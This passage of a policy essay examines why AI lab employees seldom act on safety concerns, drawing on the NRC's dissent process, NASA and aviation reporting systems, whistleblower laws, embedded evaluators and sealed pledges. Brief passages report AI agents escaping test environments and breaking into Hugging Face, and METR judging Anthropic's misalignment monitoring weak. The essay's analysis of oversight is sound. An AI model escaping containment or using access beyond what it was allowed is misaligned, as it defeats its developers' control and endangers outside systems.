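The low status of caution is a plausible reason why employees at some companies don't act on their concerns. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that safety work at OpenAI lost out to products in 2024, and the ethics staff whom Ali and Christin interviewed had the same difficulty when a launch was at stake. Few people object when objecting marks them as obstructive or naive. But Anthropic is a good test of this explanation, because caution carries prestige there and the company uses it to recruit. Its staff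 signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic also trains frontier models. Higher status seems to make people readier to express concern, but it hasn't led them to stop building. The more likely reason they continue is still fear of a less careful rival, together with the money.

None of the available studies records both whether people think the technology is inevitable and what they did about their concerns. The 2024 survey asked researchers whether AGI was inevitable, but didn't ask whether they had refused work or reported a problem. Sun recorded the belief in lab staff but couldn't follow what they later did. Widder's and Olson's teams asked software engineers what they did with their concerns, and counts of signatures record an action by lab staff, but neither source covers belief in inevitability.

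A useful study would ask lab employees in private how long their company's absence would delay the field, and how much of their own work a successor would do. It would then follow them for a year or two and record which concerns they raised, which tasks they declined and whether they left. It would have to separate concerns about flaws the company could fix from objections to building AI at all, and account for when each person's shares vest. Companies already hold much of this information, but employees would have good reason to doubt that their employer would keep their answers private, so an outside body would probably have to collect it.

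Employees could supply some evidence without a study. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic asked its staff to put on record in advance what evidence would make them leave. One Anthropic employee has published a partial list, which includes a severe or wilful violation of its safety policy and the abolition, without a good replacement, of the trust that oversees the company. Both items concern Anthropic's own conduct. To test whether the race is a reason for staying, employees would also need to state whether they would leave if rivals agreed to stop.

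## Reporting channels that answer and outside bodies that can act

Most of the lab employees known to have acted on their concerns went public or left. An employee who finds weak containment or a rushed evaluation shouldn't have to do either, because her company can fix the flaw itself. But she needs a reason to expect that someone will act on her report. Regulators and a few AI companies have tried to give employees that reason by requiring managers to reply to reports, or by letting reports reach someone outside the company who can pressure managers.

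### Channels that must reach a conclusion

*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020) compares the official dissent channels of six US agencies. Some channels only let leaders know that somebody disagrees, while others require the agency to investigate the disagreement and settle it. At the foreign aid agency USAID, staff could email their dissent, and the agency promised a substantive reply within 30 days. José Garzón, a USAID official, used the channel in 2013 to complain that the agency had too few Hispanic staff, and later wrote that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat". Donald Steinberg, the deputy administrator at the time, remembered a better outcome, saying the agency had found that requiring a master's degree screened out a disproportionate share of minority applicants and had changed its hiring standards. Both accounts may be true if nobody told Garzón about the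 change. People who never hear that their report worked may conclude that reporting is pointless.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power stations, must investigate a dispute as well as reply to it. It created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The current rules are in its *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023).

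Any employee or contractor can use the process to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. She normally has to talk to the managers responsible first. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the position she disputes, her reasons, what the agency should do instead and what could happen if it ignores her. A panel, usually of three people, then reviews the case. The chair can't be her boss or her boss's boss, and one member should come from a list she supplies. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues early on, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for hers. Under the rules, the panel must also disregard her qualifications and possible motives.

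The panel only gives advice. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that took the disputed position, makes the decision and must explain it to the employee in writing. If the decision calls for changes, managers must set completion dates and keep the employee informed. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners, but contractors can't appeal.

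| Step | Target, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Choose the panel | 10 |
| Panel reviews the case and reports | 75 |
| Manager gives a written decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |
| Appeal, if she makes one | 77 more |

The total comes to about six months, but most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, when the goal was 120. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute in which such delays matter. An emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde power station in Arizona, leaving one reactor with a single backup. The reactor's licence let it run like that for up to ten days. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the NRC agreed, and staff filed formal dissents. Even on today's timetable, a panel could still be reviewing the dissents when the 62 days ran out, so unless managers treat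 such a dissent as urgent, it can correct only later decisions of the same kind.

In 2006 the NRC added a separate procedure for people who disagree with a draft document. Staff used it almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with just over three times a year for the older process. An AI company would need the early procedure even more, because open-weight models usually match the best closed ones in less than six months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

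Dissent at the NRC does sometimes change things. In 2019 an employee appealed after managers rejected his dissent about a new type of reactor fuel, and the agency clarified its policies as a result. But in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, Harrison (2018) reports that his interviewees largely agreed the agency would keep both procedures even if dissent never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable motive for keeping them, but it doesn't help an employee who keeps quiet because she expects no change.

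Dissenters at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also say they were treated worse after speaking up. In a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of them reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work. Only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views before deciding. In 2016, everyone who answered a survey of people who had used the Differing Professional Opinion process reported negative consequences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* treats this as evidence that the agency discourages dissent. But the process receives only about three submissions a year, so the respondents may have been a handful of people, and the agency withheld the response figures because it had surveyed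 so few. In a more reliable 2015 survey of the whole agency, a fifth of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

Other agencies have addressed some of these weaknesses. At the Department of Energy, a manager needs a senior official's approval to depart from a panel's recommendations. According to Harrison, the Food and Drug Administration got better survey results after it made differing opinions much more visible. Harrison recommended that the NRC do more to publicise how its own cases end.

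Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a version of the NRC process for a possible government project to build AGI. Internal auditors could sit on the panel, and a surrogate could represent a dissenter who wants to stay anonymous. Private labs could copy most of this. Their main difficulty would be finding neutral reviewers, because nearly everyone at a lab who understands the issue probably owns shares in the company. At least one panel member would therefore have to come from outside.

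### After Challenger and Columbia

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail. After NASA officials disputed the advice, Thiokol's managers talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. The officials who made the final decision to launch hadn't known that the engineers opposed it.

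After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA created a safety office and a confidential reporting system, but these didn't prevent the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers who wanted photographs of the damage couldn't get managers to pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted but didn't send an email reminding colleagues of the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". The accident investigators found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

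NASA then gave engineering and safety staff their own chain of command, separate from the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. It also adopted a formal dissent procedure. The two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. A dissenter who doesn't accept the answer can keep appealing, up to the head of the agency. The *Challenger* engineers' warning was dropped on its way up. Under this procedure, nobody can drop an objection that way, because both sides have to approve the document.

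The new arrangements had a public test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. They recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, since the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though one safe flight is little evidence about a small risk. Their warning reached the person who could act on it, complete and in time, and he explained why he was overruling it, which is the most a dissent channel can guarantee.

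### Confidential reports that everyone can read

In aviation, the person who knows about a danger may have helped to cause it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach to Dulles airport, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their employer, which warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

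When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking for confidential reports, pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the sender, remove identifying details, and add reports to a public, searchable database. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have sent in more than two million reports.

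A pilot can search NASA's database of safety reports to see whether others have noticed the same problem, which an employee at an AI company usually can't do. But NASA can only pass on a warning. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before an army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that helicopters and airliners had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in just over three years. The FAA already had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

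AI companies could share reports of near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment, in much the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI models already in use. Reports about models still in development would be harder to publish, since they could expose a company's secrets or show other people how to cause the same harm. A neutral party would have to decide what to leave out, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

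### Feeling safe and expecting action

In the 2023 staff survey of England's National Health Service, which more than 700,000 people answered, about 62% agreed that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about 50% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. So at least 12% of respondents felt safe but were not confident that their concern would be addressed, and a stronger promise of protection would do little for them.

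These figures fit the research by Sherf's team, which found that feeling safe mattered most for silence and expecting to have an impact for speaking up. A lab could ask its staff whether they feel safe raising concerns, whether they expect a response, and whether it would matter if the company changed course while its rivals carried on. Managers could then see which problem they had. If staff feel safe and expect a response but think it would make no difference, a better hotline won't solve the problem.

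Boeing's case shows that a reporting channel alone can do little. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In the summer before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but the company continued production. Boeing introduced a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but an expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 found that many employees were confused about which of the company's reporting systems to use and doubted that it would protect them from retaliation.

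A month before that report, a panel had blown out of a new Boeing airliner in flight. Boeing said its staff submitted over 500% more Speak Up reports in January and February 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The system had hardly changed, but managers were now telling everyone to use it, and regulators and reporters were watching the company. Employees may have felt safer reporting, or thought for the first time that someone would have to respond.

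AI companies' own policies mostly protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven AI companies in mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic promises staff a way to anonymously report breaches of its scaling policy, which sets safeguards for more capable models, but an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report.

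### Recipients outside the company

Written dissent can be useful to outsiders as well as managers. In September 2026 the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order, including its limits on radiation exposure. Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on two spending panels, wrote to ask the agency for every formal dissent its staff had filed about the changes, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). As members of the minority, they could not force the NRC to comply. They could ask for specific documents only because the agency requires dissents and replies to be in writing. Congress had already required the agency by law to account for its treatment of dissenters, which led to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

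Going to outsiders directly is riskier. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, sent congressional offices an unclassified report about the danger that a dam failure would pose to a nuclear reactor downstream. The agency's inspector general, whose job includes upholding whistleblower protections, referred him to the Justice Department for prosecution. The prosecutor declined the case and Criscione kept his job, but the episode probably didn't encourage his colleagues to do the same.

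Among American states, California has gone furthest on AI. An expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, named whistleblower protection and outside evaluation as key ways to learn more about what AI companies are doing. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, in September 2025. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not punish or contractually silence a covered employee who reports a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company able to investigate or correct it.

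The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

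SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team should qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon probably wouldn't. He could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but he had none to report.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and show reports and responses to the company's directors at least every quarter. The monthly update directly addresses the problem Garzón described, but the company still rules on complaints about itself without a panel, and the employee has no right of appeal.

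Employees may also find it hard to prove a "specific and substantial danger". Hastings-Woodhouse discusses nearly the same phrase in a federal law that protects government contractors. Experts disagree so much about how likely AI disasters are, and when they might happen, that an employee could struggle to show that a danger is specific. She points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Even if an employee persuades the attorney general, SB 53 only allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach. It doesn't let the attorney general stop a training run because it is dangerous.

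European law protects more people and gives its regulator more power. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies and authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, the person may go public. Since 2 August 2026, these protections have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to inspect the most capable models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting website in November 2025.

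The directive protects reports about breaches of law, so it may not cover a researcher who reports a legal training run she thinks is reckless. Most people who work at frontier developers also live outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but EU law won't help her much if her employer fires her.

American employees outside California have less legal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even if the conduct they report breaks no specific rule, and let them take complaints of retaliation to the Department of Labor. The bill was still pending in early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to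 reintroduce it.

### Paying for information

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, can pay people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million between 10% and 30% of the money. Beri and Baker note that this programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023, and they recommend similar rewards for AI. Money was among the motives in 27% of their 30 cases, even though rewards were rarely available.

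Some people would have reported without a reward, so the sums recovered don't prove that rewards make people report. Better evidence comes from comparing people who can earn a reward with people who can't. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. But health care differs from other industries in many ways. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee made a closer comparison between companies whose staff gained a new incentive from the SEC programme and companies whose staff could already earn rewards under state laws. They estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely.

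The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in the 2023 financial year and gave awards to 68 people. Awards usually come years after the tip, so the two figures describe different cases, but they suggest that few tips earn an award. The SEC pays only for tips that lead to successful enforcement, so the prospect of a reward is unlikely to persuade someone who is sure that her report can't change anything.

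An AI reward programme in California would lack the large fines that fund the SEC's awards. Thirty per cent of the state's maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, which is small next to the shares a senior researcher might lose. The EU's fines are large enough, but it doesn't pay rewards. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, and a 10% reward would be $150 million. An AI regulator would also find it harder to decide who had earned a reward. Financial regulators have long experience of proving that a company lied in its accounts, but no law defines when a training run is too dangerous to continue.

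The SEC can already act on some AI cases. In July 2024, people at OpenAI complained to it that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. A lab might also break securities law if it misled investors about a safety test, but not if it told them the truth about a dangerous model.

### Evaluators inside the labs

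An employee can show a problem to an embedded evaluator without filing a complaint, and the evaluator may find it without her help.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

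A review that METR published in October shows how access to unpublished evidence helps outside reviewers, and how redaction limits what they can tell the public. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could say publicly that it had lowered its opinion, but it couldn't publish all the evidence that had changed its mind.

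Unlike METR, a bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish, and it works inside Anthropic only with the company's permission. Even examiners with legal powers can be timid. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach cite a 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve, which supervised some of the largest American banks. The review described employees who had noticed problems before the financial crisis but not responded, and who were afraid to contradict their superiors. An evaluator who wants her organisation to keep its access, and perhaps hopes to work at a lab herself one day, may feel similar pressure.

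Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR weeks before announcing its agreements with the four organisations, and the dispute over why has probably made some of his former colleagues more careful. A clause that names the people an evaluator may speak to and protects what they say would help more than a general promise of openness.

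### The rivals who carry on

All these arrangements work best for problems that one company can fix. The NRC's rules exclude issues outside its jurisdiction, which is sensible for a nuclear regulator. If a lab copied the rule, it could turn away a researcher who objects that nobody should build superintelligence, on the grounds that the company doesn't control what its competitors build. If the lab accepted her dissent, an honest panel might promptly reply in writing that she is right about the danger but that the company should continue because, as she already feared, stopping alone would achieve little.

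Hastings-Woodhouse avoids much of this difficulty by imagining a single government project. Its leaders could set thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake them, although they would still have to worry about China. Private labs have to worry about both. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to judge whether each company is keeping its promises, but it can't make either of them pause.

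## Rights to refuse, joint commitments and professional norms

An employee can trust her managers to listen and still see no point in refusing a task, because she expects a colleague or a rival company to do it instead. Refusing avoids this problem only if the people who would replace her also refuse, or if nobody else can do the work. American doctors have come close to this in some states, for a while, by declining to help with executions.

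### When the doctors withdrew

California planned to execute Michael Morales just after midnight on 21 February 2006. Like most states at the time, it used three drugs: one to make the prisoner unconscious, one to paralyse him and one to stop his heart. If the first drug failed, he would be in agony and unable to show it. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, therefore told the state either to use only the first kind of drug or to have an expert in anaesthesia confirm that Morales was unconscious. California found two anaesthesiologists who agreed to attend. They pulled out at the last minute after learning that they would have to step in if Morales woke up, which they considered unethical. The state then proposed to execute him that evening with an overdose of a single drug, but Fogel wanted a licensed medical professional to inject it. California couldn't find one before the death warrant expired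 at midnight.

Ten months later Fogel ruled that the way California carried out lethal injections was unconstitutional. Lawsuits over new procedures continued until Governor Newsom suspended executions in 2019, and the state has not executed anyone since January 2006. Judges and lawyers did most of the work that led to this halt. The two doctors could set off the process only because a court had just made people like them necessary. The American Medical Association had told its members since 1980 not to take part in executions, but states had used prison staff, paramedics and the few doctors who were willing.

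A judge in Missouri imposed a similar requirement a few months after the Morales case. The state wrote to nearly 300 anaesthesiologists, and none agreed to help. If each of 300 doctors had a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. So if a job needs only one person, a norm against doing it will usually fail to prevent it, even when 99% of the people who could do it refuse.

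Missouri got around the refusals by appealing. In 2007 a higher court decided that the constitution did not require an anaesthesiologist, and the state resumed executions in 2009. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it could revoke the certification of members who took part in executions, and they could then lose their hospital jobs. But many states keep the names of their execution teams secret, so the board may never find out who took part. Some doctors also have their own reasons for taking part. One told Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, that it would be wrong to walk away and abandon the prisoner. AI researchers who stay to make the product safer reason in much the same way.

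Drug companies also tried refusing to supply executions. Hospira, the only American manufacturer of the anaesthetic that most states used, stopped making it in 2011. States switched to another sedative. When its maker blocked sales to prisons, states bought copies from small pharmacies whose names they kept secret. Alabama turned to nitrogen gas in 2024 and South Carolina to a firing squad in 2025. Executions in the United States fell from 53 in 2006 to 11 in 2021, then rose to more than 40 in 2025. The drug shortage explains only part of the fall, because juries had also become less willing to pass death sentences.

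States struggled to replace people who refused to take part in executions when a court required a scarce skill and the warrant was about to expire. They managed easily once a higher court dropped the requirement or another method was acceptable. AI companies are in a stronger position on these points than the prisons were, since no law requires any particular expert to approve a training run. A legislature could change that by requiring a licensed engineer to approve each run, as many places do for bridge plans.

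AI employees have an advantage over the doctors because one willing person is not enough to train a frontier model. If a project needs 300 researchers and 1,000 are available, it stalls once more than 700 refuse, whereas an execution goes ahead unless every doctor refuses. This advantage shrinks as models take over more of the work.

### Permission to stop the work

Since 2013, American regulations have required operators of offshore oil rigs to let anyone on a rig halt an activity that poses an imminent danger, and to protect people who do so. This power is stronger than a right to refuse, because the work can't resume until someone with the authority to decide has judged it safe. The operator therefore can't bypass an objector by giving her task to someone else.

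Stop-work authority does little good if nobody uses it. The crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* had this authority in April 2010, when a pressure test on their well gave worrying results. Nobody stopped the job, and the well blew out that night, killing eleven people.

An AI company could give its staff the same authority to halt tests of agents and training runs, which would be useful where containment is weak. OpenAI paused parts of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Fortune reported that it paused training again in September 2026 after another escape. No frontier developer seems to have published a rule that lets any employee halt work before an escape. Stopping one test for a day would barely slow a company in the race, so "our rivals would carry on" is a poor argument against such a rule.

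American law also protects some individual refusals. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, from which a colleague had fallen to his death less than two weeks earlier. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the rule that protected them. To rely on it, an employee must reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to bring in an inspector. A researcher who thinks her work could end in catastrophe two years from now doesn't meet that test.

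British law is broader, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British employer may not punish an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger that she reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal decided that these words covered the public, in a case about a chef who refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat. A researcher might try the same argument about a model that is due for release next week with a known, dangerous flaw. The argument would probably fail if she objected to building powerful AI at all, because a court would doubt that the danger was imminent.

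California forbids employers to punish employees for refusing to break the law. The state's AI law, SB 53, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety researcher there could refuse to write one. Building superintelligence is legal, however, so an employee who refuses to help with it has no such protection.

Legislators can also protect people who refuse to do lawful work. A 1994 US law lets prison staff refuse to take part in federal executions on moral or religious grounds. AI developers have no equivalent protection. Such a right would let a researcher who objects keep her job, but it wouldn't slow the work down. It might even help the company, because managers would know in advance whom to leave off the project.

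### Sealed pledges

An employer can easily punish and replace one person who refuses, so people who would refuse together each wait for the others. In a 2012 law review article, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a remedy they called an information escrow. Someone with a complaint gives it to a neutral agent, who holds it until a condition the complainant chose is met. A woman reporting harassment might ask the agent to pass on her complaint only if someone else has complained about the same man. The nonprofit Callisto launched such a service for American students in 2015.

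The same device could hold pledges to refuse work. For example, a law firm could invite researchers at an AI company to sign a sealed promise not to work on any training run that outside evaluators haven't approved. The firm would check that each signer works at the company, but tell nobody who had signed or how many. It would set a threshold of 150 signers and a closing date. If fewer than 150 people had signed by then, it would destroy the pledges. Otherwise it would send the company all the names together.

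Suppose 200 people sign, and that the company could afford to fire ten of them, chosen at random, before its work suffered.

| What happens | Names the company sees | A signer's chance of losing her job |
|---|---|---|
| One person signs an open letter alone | 1 | 100% |
| 149 sealed pledges by the closing date | 0 | 0% |
| 150 sealed pledges | 150 | 6.7% |
| 200 sealed pledges | 200 | 5% |

Someone who signs the sealed pledge is exposed only alongside at least 149 others, so her risk is at most one in fifteen. If the pledge fails, she loses nothing and her manager doesn't know that she signed. By contrast, the researcher who starts an open letter takes nearly all the risk herself.

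An escrow can also repair the broken chain in Granovetter's model, where one employee out of a hundred raised her threshold from 1 to 2 and so kept 98 others from acting. Let each person write her own threshold on her pledge. If *r* people act, each of them sees *r* − 1 others, so the agent looks for the largest *r* that satisfies

*F*(*r* − 1) ≥ *r*,

where *F* counts the people whose threshold is at or below a given number. In the broken chain nobody's threshold is above 99, so *F*(99) = 100 and the agent can release all hundred names. When people act one after another in the open, they stop at the smallest group that holds together. An escrow can find the largest.

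An escrow works only if the agent is trustworthy and able to resist a subpoena. Researchers may also free ride, since one who expects 180 colleagues to sign may leave the risk to them. Others may break their promises once the names are released. In 2016 the Free State Project reached its goal of 20,000 people who had promised to move to New Hampshire if that many others did, but by 2022 only about 6,200 had moved. Escrow is also the wrong way to report a falsified safety test, because the model could be on sale before a second witness came forward.

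No scheme of this kind for AI staff seems to be public. *Pacing the Frontier* came closest, because its organisers gathered most of the names in private and published them together. The statement now has 1,386 signatures, but signatories did not promise to do anything. In 2025 the campaign around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invited the general public, not just AI staff, to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others did the same.

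An escrow could also address doubts about rivals. The agent might release the pledges only if 100 researchers at each of four companies had signed, so that no group would refuse while the other three carried on. This arrangement would be harder to organise, and it would look like an agreement between competitors, which has caused trouble for the companies themselves.

### Companies that would slow if others did

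AI companies already make some of their safety promises conditional on what competitors do, but mostly in ways that weaken the promises. The framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that such unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

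Under a conditional commitment to slow down, each company would promise restraint if enough of the others showed it. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter. As Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the company said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. That promise applies only if a rival is both ahead and careful, and OpenAI alone judges whether it is. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, he said he thought so.

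Several rivals backed Amodei's plan for pacing AI on 12 September 2026, the day he published it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had, and wrote that AI development should be slower than it could be, though still rapid. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote his view that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

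None of these statements was a conditional commitment in the strict sense, because nobody named a limit that they would observe if the others did. Anthropic's later training delay was unilateral. Amodei said Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own, but he thought limits on the rate of progress needed the whole industry. So the companies have agreed on the direction but have not told one another what limits they would accept.

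### What would keep a promise honest

Take the two companies from the earlier example, where stopping together is worth 4 to each, racing is worth 2, and being the only one still building is worth 5. Both promise to stop. If company A secretly continues and B doesn't notice, A gets 5. If B finds out, it starts building again and A gets 2. Let *d* be the chance that B finds out in time. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d* on average, and keeping the promise is worth 4, so A keeps it whenever

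*d* > 1/3.

The companies' promise doesn't hold without verification, but it does if an inspector catches cheating half the time, which makes the prisoner's dilemma manageable. The 50% figure comes from invented payoffs, but the example shows why verification needn't be perfect. It does need to be quick, because catching a rival a year late is no use if a few months decide the race.

Several methods could raise *d*. Embedded evaluators can see what a company is training, and METR already has people inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Felstead writes that one way labs could work together is to agree to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold, and cites a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In one version, a single auditor tests every company's models, and if one model fails, all the companies pause that line of work.

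Governments could check research as well as training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for doing so. Testing research ideas takes computing power, and few people can push the frontier forward, so inspectors should be able to watch the data centres and talk to the experts. If AI takes over much of the research, as the paper predicts, inspectors won't be able to interview automated researchers as they would people, though those systems may leave better records.

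Employees are the least expensive way to monitor an agreement between AI companies. A secret training run at a frontier developer would involve at least dozens of people, any of whom could report it. Jacob Coxon had no breach to report when he left Anthropic, because nobody had promised not to do what worried him. Once a company has promised to stay under a limit, an employee who sees it exceed that limit has a specific violation to disclose, and her disclosure can prompt every other party to respond. An agreement between companies would therefore make individual whistleblowers less replaceable and more effective.

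Voluntary promises without checks have a mixed record. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made commitments on AI safety to the White House, which set up no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on public evidence of what they had done. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%, but eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their models' weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed.

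The next accord, at the end of September 2026, was also voluntary. Six companies made promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord offered little to a worried employee who hoped Washington would make her company's rivals slow down.

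Some critics object to the companies setting the pace. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that the rules for such a technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects inevitability outright, arguing that regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A joint limit does tend to keep the companies in their current order. But this is a reason not to let the leading companies write the limit, and a rule from a legislature would attract less suspicion of this kind.

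### The lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives' statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

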